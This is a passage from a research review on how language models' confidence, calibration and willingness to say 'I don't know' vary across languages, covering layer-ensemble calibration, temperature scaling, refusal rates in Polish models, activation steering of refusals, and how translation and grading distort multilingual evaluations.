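Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence becomes less reliable after the layers that languages share. Mostly English tuning affects the output most directly, so it could distort confidence in other languages. *Lost in Multilinguality* reports a pattern consistent with this, in which Llama 2 switches from English words to the target language in its last few layers. But the option letters are the same in every language, so translating the answer can't be the direct cause here. The last layers might instead move probability from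 the letters to other tokens, which would lower confidence but could be partly corrected by renormalisation.

A lower ECE in an earlier layer can also be misleading. On a set of Bengali mathematics problems where Llama got 18% right, ECE fell from 66% at the last layer to 1.6% at layer 23. A layer that gives every token a low probability will look well calibrated when the model is usually wrong, as Llama does in Yoruba. AUROC is needed to tell whether the earlier layer better separates right answers from wrong ones.

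### How LACE chooses layers

The researchers' method, Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble (LACE), uses a different set of layers for each language. It first measures every layer's ECE on labelled questions in that language and keeps the layers that do better than the last one:

$$G^{(k)} = \{\ell : ECE_\ell^{(k)} < ECE_L^{(k)}\}$$

LACE then averages the probabilities from those layers. For example, suppose the last layer has an ECE of 25% in Tamil, and only layers 28, 29 and 30 have a lower ECE. If those three layers give an answer probabilities of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60, the answer's LACE confidence is 0.45.

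A further correction can follow. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised, changes how sharply the model prefers its top option:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

With $T = 1.5$, probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 become about 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy does too. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit a rising curve of any shape from confidence to accuracy. The table gives results on MMMLU questions that the researchers did not use to choose layers.

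| Method | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Aya ECE | Aya AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4% | 0.64 | 24.4% | 0.68 |
| Last layer, temperature scaling | 23.4% | 0.64 | 15.4% | 0.68 |
| Best single layer for all languages | 14.3% | 0.71 | 17.6% | 0.67 |
| LACE | 6.0% | 0.73 | 11.4% | 0.68 |
| LACE, isotonic regression | 3.1% | 0.69 | 3.5% | 0.67 |

For Llama, AUROC improves along with calibration, so the earlier layers contain better information about which answers are right. This also holds for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, where LACE cut ECE from 23.5% to 6.1% and raised AUROC from 0.65 to 0.79. For Aya, AUROC hardly changes, and LACE seems mainly to reduce overconfidence.

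The comparison with temperature scaling gives LACE an unfair advantage, because LACE uses labels from each language while the correction in the second row uses one temperature for all languages. Using a separate temperature for each language on the last layer would be fairer. LACE does less well on open-ended questions. On trivia, it reduced Llama's average ECE only from 24.4% to 20.8%, and in English ECE rose from 15.5% to 18.2%.

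Zhou and colleagues call LACE training-free because it doesn't change the model's weights, but it needs labelled questions in each language. They used 1,000, and tested smaller samples by comparing the layers chosen with the original choice. The overlap, which is the number of layers in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.88 with 500 questions, 0.65 with 200 and 0.51 with 100. The choice is therefore fairly stable at 500, though the overlap doesn't show how much calibration suffers when the layers change.

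A developer might avoid some labelling by using layers chosen on another task. Layers chosen on Belebele reduced Llama's ECE on MMMLU from 22.2% to 15.6%. Mistakes in identifying the language also had little effect, as Llama's ECE rose only from 6.0% to 6.3% when 20% of the questions had the wrong language label.

### An English threshold in Tamil

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested decision models, where software acts directly on the model's confidence. These models choose among listed options, such as which tool to call or whether a request is harmful, and return a probability for each. The probabilities always add up to 1, which avoids the problem with stray tokens. The study covered 25 models in 14 languages. The models have 26 to 57 billion parameters, and all rank near the top of an English leaderboard. The study compared each language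 with English on the same items.

Accuracy fell in every language for every model, by 3.5 points on average, while confidence fell by only 1.8 points. In English, average confidence was 0.4 points above accuracy, so most of the overconfidence appeared when the language changed. Du and colleagues also set a threshold for each model so that 95% of the answers accepted in English are correct. The table shows how well that threshold works in the other languages.

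| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accuracy of accepted answers, English threshold | Share accepted when accuracy is restored to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% | 60% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% | 62% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% | 67% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% | 71% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% | 80% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% | 79% |

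For 1,000 questions, the Tamil averages work out roughly as follows.

| | Accepted | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, English threshold | 860 | 817 | 43 |
| Tamil, English threshold | 800 | 720 | 80 |
| Tamil, threshold for 95% accuracy | 600 | 570 | 30 |

With the English threshold, the system accepts fewer answers in Tamil than in English, but almost twice as many wrong ones. A stricter threshold removes 50 of the 80 wrong answers but also 150 right ones. Part of this loss occurs because the models make more errors in Tamil. Their confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones less well, with an AUROC of 0.85 in Tamil and 0.90 in English on the same items, so no threshold can fully recover the English performance.

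Finding the new threshold takes few labels. A threshold fitted on 50 labelled Tamil items gave 93.4% accuracy on the rest, and one fitted on 200 gave 94.5%. Handling the 40% of questions that the system then declines or passes to a person takes more work.

The mismatch depends heavily on the task. On reasoning questions, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points, but on knowledge questions accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by only 3.3. In Tamil, overconfidence on knowledge questions grew by 8.4 points. The true losses may all be slightly larger, because Du and colleagues had a language model translate 21% of the non-English items, and such translations were easier than human ones.

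### What the base model decides

Language accounts for 60% of the variation in accuracy loss across the 25 models, and the base model each was built on accounts for another 34%. Differences among models with the same base explain only 3%. In Tamil, the eight models built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. One developer built models on both Qwen3.8 and Google's Gemma 4, which lost 15.0 and 3.0 points respectively.

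Overconfidence depends less on the base model than the loss of accuracy does, so developers have more influence over calibration than over accuracy loss. Language explains 42% of the variation in the gap between confidence and accuracy, the base model explains 20%, and differences among models with the same base explain 22%. The best-calibrated model across the 14 languages ranked only 17th on the English leaderboard.

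Du and colleagues tested the original models and ran 81 fine-tuning experiments to separate the effects of the base model from those of later training. Most of the experiments trained small added sets of weights on 24,000 items. These are the changes in Tamil accuracy relative to English.

| Training | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.8 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.9 | −21.4 | −16.3 |
| English items only | −4.6 | −19.6 | −15.3 |
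| Including 2,000 Tamil items | −4.8 | −13.9 | −12.3 |
| Including 8,000 Tamil items | −5.4 | −11.9 | −10.8 |

The weakness existed before tuning. Tamil items helped the two Qwen models, but most of the benefit came from the first 2,000, and no mixture brought Qwen3.8's loss below about 12 points. But the base model doesn't fully determine the loss. The two published models built on Qwen3.5 lost only 4.6 points in Tamil, far less than any of the researchers' own versions, so their developers must have done something that these experiments did not reproduce.

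Tuning Gemma 4 reduced its average expected calibration error (ECE) outside English from 17.1% to about 10%, but hardly changed the accuracy loss. English-only training can also do harm that would not show up in English tests. When Qwen3.8 was trained on English examples of judging whether a passage is relevant to a query, its Tamil accuracy on that task fell from 93.7% to 67.0%, while its English accuracy changed by less than 3 points. Training on English mathematics items, however, raised Tamil accuracy in mathematics from 55.7% to 84.3%.

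General instruction tuning can worsen calibration. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that tuning on high-resource languages raised confidence substantially even in low-resource ones, with little or no gain in accuracy. Label smoothing, which trains the model to give the right answer a probability of, say, 90% instead of 100%, helped. In Du and colleagues' experiments, label smoothing slightly increased the lag between confidence and accuracy, from 1.1 points to 1.8, but they treat differences below 1 point as noise, so the two results don't really conflict.

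None of the 25 decision models is a regional model, and the Tamil training data consisted of labelled tasks, not the raw text used in continued pretraining. The results still give developers of regional models a reason to check how well a base model already handles the target language before building on it.

### A temperature for each language

Du and colleagues also tested whether temperature scaling could fix the decision models' confidence. They fitted the temperature either on 500 English items or on items in the target language. The table shows the average ECE over the 13 other languages.

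| Base | No correction | English temperature | Own temperature, 100 items | Own temperature, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (13 models) | 4.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.8 (8 models) | 4.6% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.5 (2 models) | 4.8% | 13.6% | 9.3% | 8.9% |
| All 25 models | 4.1% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 2.9% |

For Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, a temperature borrowed from English works about as well as one fitted on 100 local items. Averaged across all the models, the English temperature overcorrects, turning overconfidence of 2.7 points into underconfidence of 2.1 points. Fitting the temperature on 500 local items almost eliminates the average over- or underconfidence. For the two Qwen3.5 models, every temperature made calibration worse, so a developer should check a temperature's effect on separate labelled items before using it.

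These ECE figures combine all the tasks in a language, so overconfidence on one task can cancel underconfidence on another. Measured this way, English is worse calibrated before correction (5.2%) than the other languages (4.1%). When Du and colleagues measured each task separately and averaged the results, English was better calibrated than Tamil (7.2% compared with 9.5%). A temperature that fits a language overall may therefore be wrong for a particular task in that language.

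### Asking the model how sure it is

In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to state their confidence as a percentage. Before trying to solve a question, each model estimated its chance of answering correctly. It then answered and estimated the chance that its answer was right.

The test used 750 English trivia questions and their machine translations into Marathi, a language of western India. Native speakers used Marathi news reports to write another 201 questions about local events, such as which city a regional party leader toured in 2023.

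| Model and questions | ECE before answering | ECE after answering | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, English trivia | 19.5% | 19.4% | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, translated to Marathi | 20.5% | 18.9% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4, local Marathi | 42.1% | 28.7% | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Claude, English trivia | 7.1% | 7.7% | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude, translated to Marathi | 12.2% | 12.2% | – | – |
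| Claude, local Marathi | 37.8% | 25.5% | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Translation barely changed GPT-5.4's error and raised Claude's by about 5 points. The local questions raised error much more. Answering first reduced the error on those questions, but it remained high.

The change in language is therefore not the main problem for these models on trivia. It is less clear whether a lack of local knowledge is, because the news questions may be more obscure. Kale acknowledges that the two question sets differ in other ways. Equally obscure questions about local news in an English-speaking region would help separate the causes. The drop in AUROC is also modest, especially for GPT-5.4, whose stated confidence barely separated right from wrong answers even in English.

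Having a model answer before it states its confidence doesn't always make that confidence more reliable. On English mathematics questions, answering first raised Claude's AUROC from 0.50 to 0.79, but on logic puzzles it increased Claude's ECE from 34% to 47%. Kale also had people sort 200 wrong answers by type. Average confidence was highest for answers with invented facts, at 84% before answering and 76% after.

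A model's calibration also depends on the language in which it is asked to judge its answer. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, asked ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters whether their own answers were true, and took the probability of the word "True" as their confidence. They varied the language of the question, the answer and this final request separately, using six languages. Changing only the language of the final request shifted average expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 4 points. In an extreme case, a correct French answer got a confidence of 1.00 when the request was in English or French and below 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi.

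When a model answered in the language of the question or of the final request, AUROC rose by 0.02 to 0.03 on the two open-ended question sets. Calibration did not improve and was poor throughout, with ECE averaging 27 to 37% on the three sets. Two studies that report "confidence in Hindi" may therefore have measured different things if, for example, only one asked for the judgement in English.

This may help to explain why Zhou and colleagues found almost the same ECE in English (11.0%) and other languages (12.6%) when they used a similar method on Llama's answers to mathematics problems, with the request in English. They suspect that the English wording hid the effect of the question's language. But the same method showed a clear gap on trivia (19.2% in English and 31.7% in other languages), so the wording can't be the whole explanation. Asking Llama to rate its confidence from 1 to 9 gave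 a gap on both tasks.

Models also express confidence in ordinary phrases such as "I'm certain" or "it might be". *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measures how often confidently worded answers are wrong. Across languages, the rate was 15% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 39% for Llama 3.1 70B and 49% for Llama 3.1 8B. The rate was higher outside English. For GPT-4o, it was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin. Some of that gap would exist even if GPT-4o expressed confidence the same way in both languages, because it makes more mistakes in Mandarin. The Llama models were about equally accurate whether they sounded certain or doubtful.

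### Passing questions to a larger model

Low confidence can also be used to decide which answers to pass to a larger model. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had small models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answer first, then passed their least confident answers to a model of 3 to 4 billion from the same family. They tested Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 in English, Bengali, Hindi and Urdu. They measured confidence as the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely options, after normalising the probabilities over all the options.

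A good signal for choosing which questions to send to a larger model must identify errors that the larger model can correct, which is harder than identifying errors in general. The table shows how well low confidence identified such errors, and how much it improved accuracy over random selection when half the questions went to the larger model.

| Task | AUROC for correctable errors | Gain over random choice (points) |
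|---|---|---|
| Topic classification | 0.71 | 2.5 to 5.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.61 | 1.4 to 4.7 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 0.51 | −1.0 to 1.1 |

On knowledge and reasoning questions, confidence was almost useless. Even in the fifth of answers where the small models were most confident, 63 to 86% were wrong. The larger models could have corrected some of these errors, but the routing rule never sent them those questions.

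Ranking questions from all four languages together by confidence also sends uneven shares of them to the larger model. When it received half of all questions, it received an average of 44% of those in English, 53% in Bengali and 52% in Urdu. The gap was widest for Qwen3 on reading comprehension, where the highest and lowest shares were 30 points apart. English questions stayed with the small model more often because it was more confident about them, and this lowered English accuracy. Sending the same share from each language raised English accuracy by 1.4 points and lowered accuracy in the others by 0.3 to 0.6. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and it still differed between languages.

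## From an internal signal to saying "I don't know"

The routing rules in the previous section operate outside the model and act when its confidence is low. A model could also respond to its own signal by saying that it doesn't know. The Bielik models almost never do this, despite their strong familiarity signal.

### How often the models decline

In the first of the two Polish studies, Brzezinka had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, label all 2,520 answers about athletes as direct statements, refusals or hedges. It labeled two as refusals and one as a hedge. Two-thirds of the answers, roughly 1,680, were about obscure or invented athletes, so the models had good reason to decline. Both refusals came from the largest model. Brzezinka takes this as a sign that the ability to refuse emerges with size, but two cases are too few to support a trend.

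The second study covered the largest model in each of four families. Each model gave five answers about each of 240 real and 80 invented names.

| Model | Refusals, real names | Refusals, invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 533 of 1,200 | 246 of 400 |

Brzezinka counted refusals by searching for stock Polish phrases. A similar search in the first study missed both of Bielik's refusals and mistook a song title for one, but the method worked better this time. Claude Opus 4.8 reread the 4,800 answers about real names and agreed with the phrase search on 99% of them.

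Gemma's refusals depend heavily on the kind of name. It declined 58% of the time for real athletes, 64% for writers and 52% for musicians, but only 3% for cities, even though the list of cities includes places whose Wikipedia pages get almost no visits. Brzezinka describes this as caution about biographies on top of a knowledge signal. Familiarity also plays a part. In the first study, Gemma declined all five times for 7 of the 42 famous athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 24 of the invented ones.

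The smaller Gemma-4 E4B did not decline all five times for any athlete, yet its probe separated famous names from obscure ones with an average AUROC of 0.94, the same as the larger model's. Similarly, PLLuM's Polish adaptation came with a stronger familiarity signal but no refusals.

Refusals can be rare in larger commercial models too. *HealMed* (2026) asked four of them open-ended medical questions in nine languages, and GPT-4o had the highest overall refusal rate, at 0.44%. Those models may have known most of the answers, so their low refusal rates are less worrying than Bielik's rate on nonexistent athletes.

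### The one-sentence prompt

Every prompt in the Polish studies ended with an instruction to answer in one sentence. This might lead an instruction-tuned model to produce a description whether or not it has the facts for one. But Gemma-4 12B often declined when given the same prompts, so the instruction doesn't rule out refusal. The comparison is also fair evidence that Gemma and Bielik behave differently under the same conditions.

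Brzezinka did not test what Bielik would do if the prompt invited it to admit ignorance. In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) show how much such an invitation can matter. They gave six models 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 versions with essential information removed or contradicted, in English, French and Greek. One prompt told the model to solve the problem, and another added that it could call the problem unsolvable.

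Llama-Krikri, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model adapted to Greek, almost never called a problem unsolvable under the first prompt. It did so far more often under the second prompt, particularly in Greek, but it also rejected more of the solvable Greek problems. Bielik might respond similarly, though recognising a faulty mathematics problem is a different task from recognising an unfamiliar name.

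A prompt can also make a model abstain too often. According to *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models sometimes choose "Unknown" for questions they can answer, and prompt format can matter as much as calibration. A refusal rate therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and Bielik's near-zero rate may be higher or lower with a different prompt.

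### Steering Gemma's refusals

Brzezinka next tested whether changing the familiarity signal changes the model's behaviour. The test needed a model that sometimes refuses to answer, which left only Gemma-4 12B. Brzezinka averaged its activations on questions about famous athletes and subtracted the average for questions about obscure and invented ones, then shifted the activations in one middle layer along the resulting direction while the model answered.

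| Athletes | Refusal rate, no shift | Shifted towards "unfamiliar" | Shifted towards "familiar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous (42) | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Obscure and invented (84) | 0.73 | – | 0.00 |

Refusals changed steadily with the size of the shift. With a large enough shift towards "familiar", Gemma wrote fluent biographies of athletes who don't exist.

As a control, Brzezinka applied equally large shifts in random directions. None produced a Polish refusal, so disturbing Gemma's activations isn't enough by itself to cause one. But at the strengths where the familiarity shift made Gemma refuse for every famous name, all the control outputs were too garbled to contain a sensible refusal. A stricter control would use another meaningful direction that leaves the text fluent, such as the difference between athletes and writers. The familiarity direction may also partly capture popularity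 or the form of the names.

Brzezinka built the direction from the same athletes used to test it, which could exaggerate the effect. This is probably a minor problem, because a direction built from only some of the athletes separated the others by familiarity about as well as the original did (AUROC 0.80 for both). However, Brzezinka didn't repeat the steering on new names.

A second direction, from a later layer, separates the questions about unfamiliar athletes that Gemma refused from those it answered. Shifting activations away from this direction cut the refusal rate for unfamiliar athletes from 0.73 to 0.36, but shifting towards it did not change the rate for famous ones. Whether Gemma refuses therefore seems to depend on more than the familiarity signal.

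### Does the model normally use the direction?

Steering shows that shifting Gemma's activations along the direction affects its refusals. Brzezinka shifted them at every token, including those of the answer, and by amounts that may never occur naturally, so the result doesn't show that ordinary differences along the direction determine which questions Gemma refuses.

Dispersion predicts well which famous athletes Gemma refuses to describe (AUROC 0.96), but it does little better than guessing for obscure and invented athletes (about 0.6), even though steering works on both groups.

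Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined the same problem in English. They took the "unknown" direction that Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma 2 and repeated the steering on 400 questions about unfamiliar names. Abstention rose from 33% to 79%. When they then set the signal near the top of its range on ordinary questions, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error.

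They also swapped values between matched questions about known and unknown names. Let $A_K$ and $A_U$ be the abstention rates on the two kinds of question. If $A_{K \leftarrow U}$ is the rate on known names when the signal has the value from an unknown one, and $A_{U \leftarrow K}$ is the rate for the opposite swap, then

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{A_{K \leftarrow U} - A_K}{A_U - A_K}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{A_U - A_{U \leftarrow K}}{A_U - A_K}$$

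The first ratio measures how much of the normal difference in abstention the signal alone can produce. The second measures how much of that difference disappears without the signal.

| Signal | Installed | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" direction from Ferrando and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Difference between averages, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Difference between averages, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

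In Llama, abstention is normally about 45 points higher on unknown names than on known ones. Installing the "unknown" value on known names raises abstention by about 40 points, but removing it from unknown names lowers abstention by only about 3. Other parts of the network may carry the same information, which would let Llama abstain without this copy. In Gemma 2, removing the difference between averages has a larger effect than installing it. The small effects in the first row are not distinguishable from zero.

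Brzezinka's direction is also a difference between averages, so Gemma-4 might depend on it heavily, as Gemma 2 seems to, or hardly at all, like Llama. A swap limited to the end of the question, using new names, would test this better than stronger steering.

The same shift would not necessarily make Bielik refuse, either. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly detects invented places, such as "Norlandia" in a question about its capital, but lowers the probability of words that begin a refusal. A model can evidently have a strong internal signal that doesn't help it decline to answer.

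### Deciding before the model answers

A developer can add that connection outside the model. In gating, a probe reads the activations at the end of the question, and a rule then determines whether the model answers from memory, searches first or declines. For example, Bielik might describe Robert Lewandowski from memory but search first when asked about a third-division player.

The coverage of such a gate is the share of questions it lets the model answer, and its risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a probe ranks five athletes from most to least familiar, and the model would answer correctly about three of them.

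| Athletes answered | Last answer added | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | Right | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | Wrong | 60% | 33% |
| 4 | Right | 80% | 25% |
| 5 | Wrong | 100% | 40% |

A developer who accepts a risk of 25% could answer the first four and send the fifth to search. To compare gates without choosing a threshold, researchers average the risk over all levels of coverage. If $e_i$ is 1 when the $i$-th answer in the ranking is wrong and 0 when it is right, the area under the risk–coverage curve is

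$$AURC = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i\right)$$

The ranking in the table scores 0.20, where lower is better. The best possible order scores 0.13, and a random order averages 0.40, which is the overall error rate.

Brzezinka compared gates on the 320 names, counting a name as an error if most of the model's five answers about it were wrong.

| Model | Error rate, no gate | AURC, probe | AURC, semantic entropy |
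|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.38 |

Semantic entropy has a better average than the probe, 0.71 against 0.80, almost entirely because of Gemma. Over the other three models, semantic entropy averages 0.82 and the probe 0.83. The probe needs much less compute because it takes only one pass over the question. Semantic entropy works only after the model has answered, so it can't save the compute used to answer.

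The probe's score of 0.70 is roughly halfway between the 0.84 expected from a random ranking of Bielik's answers and the 0.55 or so expected from a perfect one. Dispersion, at 0.72, is only slightly worse for Bielik and needs far fewer labels. Even a perfect gate would have to send 84% of these names to search, because Bielik's answers about them are mostly wrong. Brzezinka tested only the ranking, not whether search would then produce correct answers.

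Because the probe learned to recognise real names, its score poorly predicts whether the answer will be right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.41 to 0.64. Recalibrating on graded answers reduces the ECE to at most 0.06, but always predicting the overall error rate would do as well on this measure. The gate's value depends on how well it ranks names, and a developer would still need graded answers to choose a threshold.

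### When a refusal counts as a correct answer

Gemma's row in the table is misleading because of the grading. Its probe scores 0.71, worse than the 0.60 a random order would give, although the same probe separates Gemma's real and invented names well. The strict grader had to mark every answer as correct or incorrect, and it accepted many refusals as correct. Brzezinka puts the share at about 88%, but a recount in the same paper gives 327 of 543, or 60%.

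Gemma refuses mostly when a name is unfamiliar. The probe correctly gives those names low scores, but the grader counts many of the refusals as successes. The probe's AUROC for predicting errors is therefore 0.41, which is below chance, as if Gemma were less reliable on familiar names. Semantic entropy probably benefits from counting refusals as successes, because five refusals all mean the same thing and so have low entropy, which predicts a correct answer.

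Excluding the refusals raises Gemma's error rate from 0.60 to 0.90. It answered questions about 149 names and was mostly correct about only 13. All the gates then have an AURC between 0.83 and 0.93, so none clearly improves on a random order. There are too few correct answers to say which signal is better.

The opposite rule would distort the results too. If a model answers four out of ten questions, gets one right and declines the rest, its accuracy is 70% when refusals count as correct and 10% when they count as errors. Of the answers it gave, 25% were right. Counting right, wrong and declined answers separately avoids this problem, and Brzezinka names this as the main improvement the evaluation needs.

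### Training models to abstain

Developers can also train the model to decline. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes the usual method, in which researchers test which questions a model can answer and then fine-tune it to answer those and decline the rest. The fine-tuned model may still make things up, or it may decline too often. *Krutrim LLM* (2025) reports a related step for a multilingual Indian model. An early version gave false facts in about 33% of its answers to factual questions, and the developers then trained it not to answer when the sources it was given lacked the answer.

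Other training can work against this. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that instruction-tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many errors with at least 95% confidence as their base versions. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), larger models were no better at abstaining, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made one family of models worse at it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that trained abstention generalises poorly to new subjects and that fine-tuning can weaken it. Adapting an English-centric model to Polish could therefore remove whatever ability it had to abstain.

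Much of this research is in English, and *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), which trains models to abstain on questions about time, lists that as a limitation. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) published the first study of abstention across languages, *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*. They applied methods developed in English to translated multiple-choice questions in high-resource languages and in low-resource ones, including Bengali and Tamil. They measured the share of questions on which the model kept a correct answer or rejected a wrong one.

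With the method based on instruction tuning, GPT-4 scored 0.79 on exam questions in high-resource languages and 0.47 in low-resource ones. Asking models to state their confidence also failed. Aya 13B, a multilingual model, gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question in the low-resource languages. Feng and colleagues did better by having the model criticise its own answer in three related languages before deciding whether to keep it. With this approach, GPT-4 scored 0.68 in the low-resource languages, compared with about 0.62 for the best earlier method.

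When the model is usually wrong, a system can score well on this measure by rejecting everything. The accuracy of Datta and colleagues' probes has the same problem. Scores on this measure should therefore be reported with the model's accuracy.

Feedback can be wrong, so *CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) tries to filter it. The method compares the model's decisions with and without feedback and uses the feedback only if the decisions differ enough. On exam questions, GPT-4o's average rose from 0.725 to 0.738. With ChatGPT on commonsense questions, the method scored 0.583, below the 0.595 of a simpler method that checks answers for conflicts. Both approaches use prompts and don't change the model's weights, so the results are little evidence of whether trained abstention transfers.

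Zoumpoulidi and colleagues' adapted models are more like Bielik and PLLuM. With the prompt that allowed abstention, the original Llama 3.1 8B abstained better in English than in French or Greek. The French- and Greek-adapted versions each abstained most in the language they were adapted to, but also wrongly rejected more solvable problems in that language. The adaptation seems to have lowered the threshold for abstaining without making the models much better at distinguishing solvable from unsolvable problems. A probe on the Greek-adapted model still detected unsolvable problems better in English, by 0.08 in AUROC.

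The evidence of failed transfer is stronger for another kind of refusal, declining harmful requests. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), four open models refused 83 to 100% of harmful requests in English but only 5 to 60% in Somali. The models' poor comprehension of Somali may explain some of the difference, and refusing a harmful request is different from admitting ignorance. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that safety training on a balanced mix of languages also preserved correctness in low-resource languages better than training in English alone.

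None of these studies trains a model to say "I don't know" using only English questions and then measures how often it does so in another language. Bielik would suit such an experiment because it almost never declines to answer and its familiarity signal works with both Polish and English questions. The experiment would need to count refusals about famous athletes as well as invented ones, since a model that learned only to refuse more often would look successful on the invented names.

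## How translated questions and automatic graders affect the results

Testing a model in Polish after training it to abstain in English would require Polish questions and a way to grade the answers. The questions and the grading can each create a false difference between languages or hide a real one.

### The same questions, translated twice

Du and colleagues, whose decision models became more overconfident outside English, also tested how much the choice of translator affects the results. All 25 models answered the same questions in English, in the benchmark's human translation and in a language model's translation. The questions came from Belebele, which tests reading comprehension, and XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

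| Average accuracy | English | Human translation | Language model's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| XNLI | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |

The models scored higher on the language model's translation in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, and 12 of these differences were statistically significant on their own. The deficit relative to English shrank from 15.3 points to 6.2 on Belebele in Tamil, and from 14.4 points to 5.0 on XNLI in Vietnamese. The models were also less overconfident on the language model's translation.

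Du and colleagues think that language models keep their translations close to the English, which makes them easier for other models than human translations. But human translators also make mistakes that can make a question harder or impossible to answer, in which case the human version would exaggerate the gap. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because that would require Tamil speakers to read both versions. It also covers only two benchmarks and one translating model. Still, people who ask questions in Tamil don't write translated English, so the human translations are probably a better guide to ordinary use.

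The choice of translator can change which language looks weaker. On safety tasks in the main study, the models lost 15 points in Swahili and 5 in Tamil, but people had translated the Swahili toxicity questions, while a language model had translated the Tamil ones.

Several of the detection studies used language models for translation, including GPT-4o-mini (Datta and colleagues) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (Alvi and colleagues). Their results may therefore understate how much worse models do in Bengali or Amharic. This is less certain for short recall questions, where the name is probably harder for models than the phrasing.

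### Translations that break the question

Names are also especially easy to mistranslate. When Datta and colleagues were choosing a translation system, some candidates translated the company name "Future Shop" into Hindi as "shop of the future", and "Spectre" as "ghosts". A model may know the company and still fail such a question because its name was mistranslated.

GPT-4o-mini handled names better. The researchers, who included native speakers of Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, checked 600 of its translated question–answer pairs and found about 90% correct, ranging from 80% for official languages in Hindi to 96% for capitals in Urdu. Most of the errors were typos or variant spellings of names. A variant spelling in the question can stop a model from recognising a place, and one in the reference answer can cause a right answer to be marked wrong.

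Translated multiple-choice questions can also have options that no longer match the source. Yeom and colleagues audited 144 items from MMMLU, the exam set that Zhou and colleagues used to measure calibration, and found major defects in 38, including 23 with mismatched options. If the right answer has moved from B to C but the answer key still lists B, a model that chooses correctly gets no credit, and its high confidence counts as overconfidence. The same audit found only one major defect in each of two open-ended question sets. Du and colleagues also removed 237 misaligned items from their own exam questions before testing.

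Translation can make the gap between English and other languages look smaller if the wording stays close to English, or larger if it garbles names or answer options.

### Translated facts and local facts

Even a perfect translation leaves a question's subject unchanged. A Bengali question about the capital of Irion County, Texas, tests whether a model can recall in Bengali a fact it probably learned in English, while a question about a Bengali novelist may test whether the model learned the fact at all.

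A signal can work on one kind of question and fail on the other. On the Texas question, a probe may detect that the model has the fact and still miss an error the model makes when switching languages. On a local question, a multilingual model may have almost no knowledge to detect, and a signal that varies as little as Gemma-4's does for Polish names would give little warning that the model is more likely to be wrong about an obscure athlete than a famous one.

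A regional model may have the opposite problem, because more of its errors may be about local people it partly knows, and a familiarity signal tends to miss such errors. Bielik's signal is strong for Polish athletes, but Brzezinka tested it almost entirely on Polish names, so this result is little evidence of how well the signal would work for Texas counties.

Kale's comparison of translated trivia with local Marathi news comes closest to a direct test, but it covers only stated confidence.

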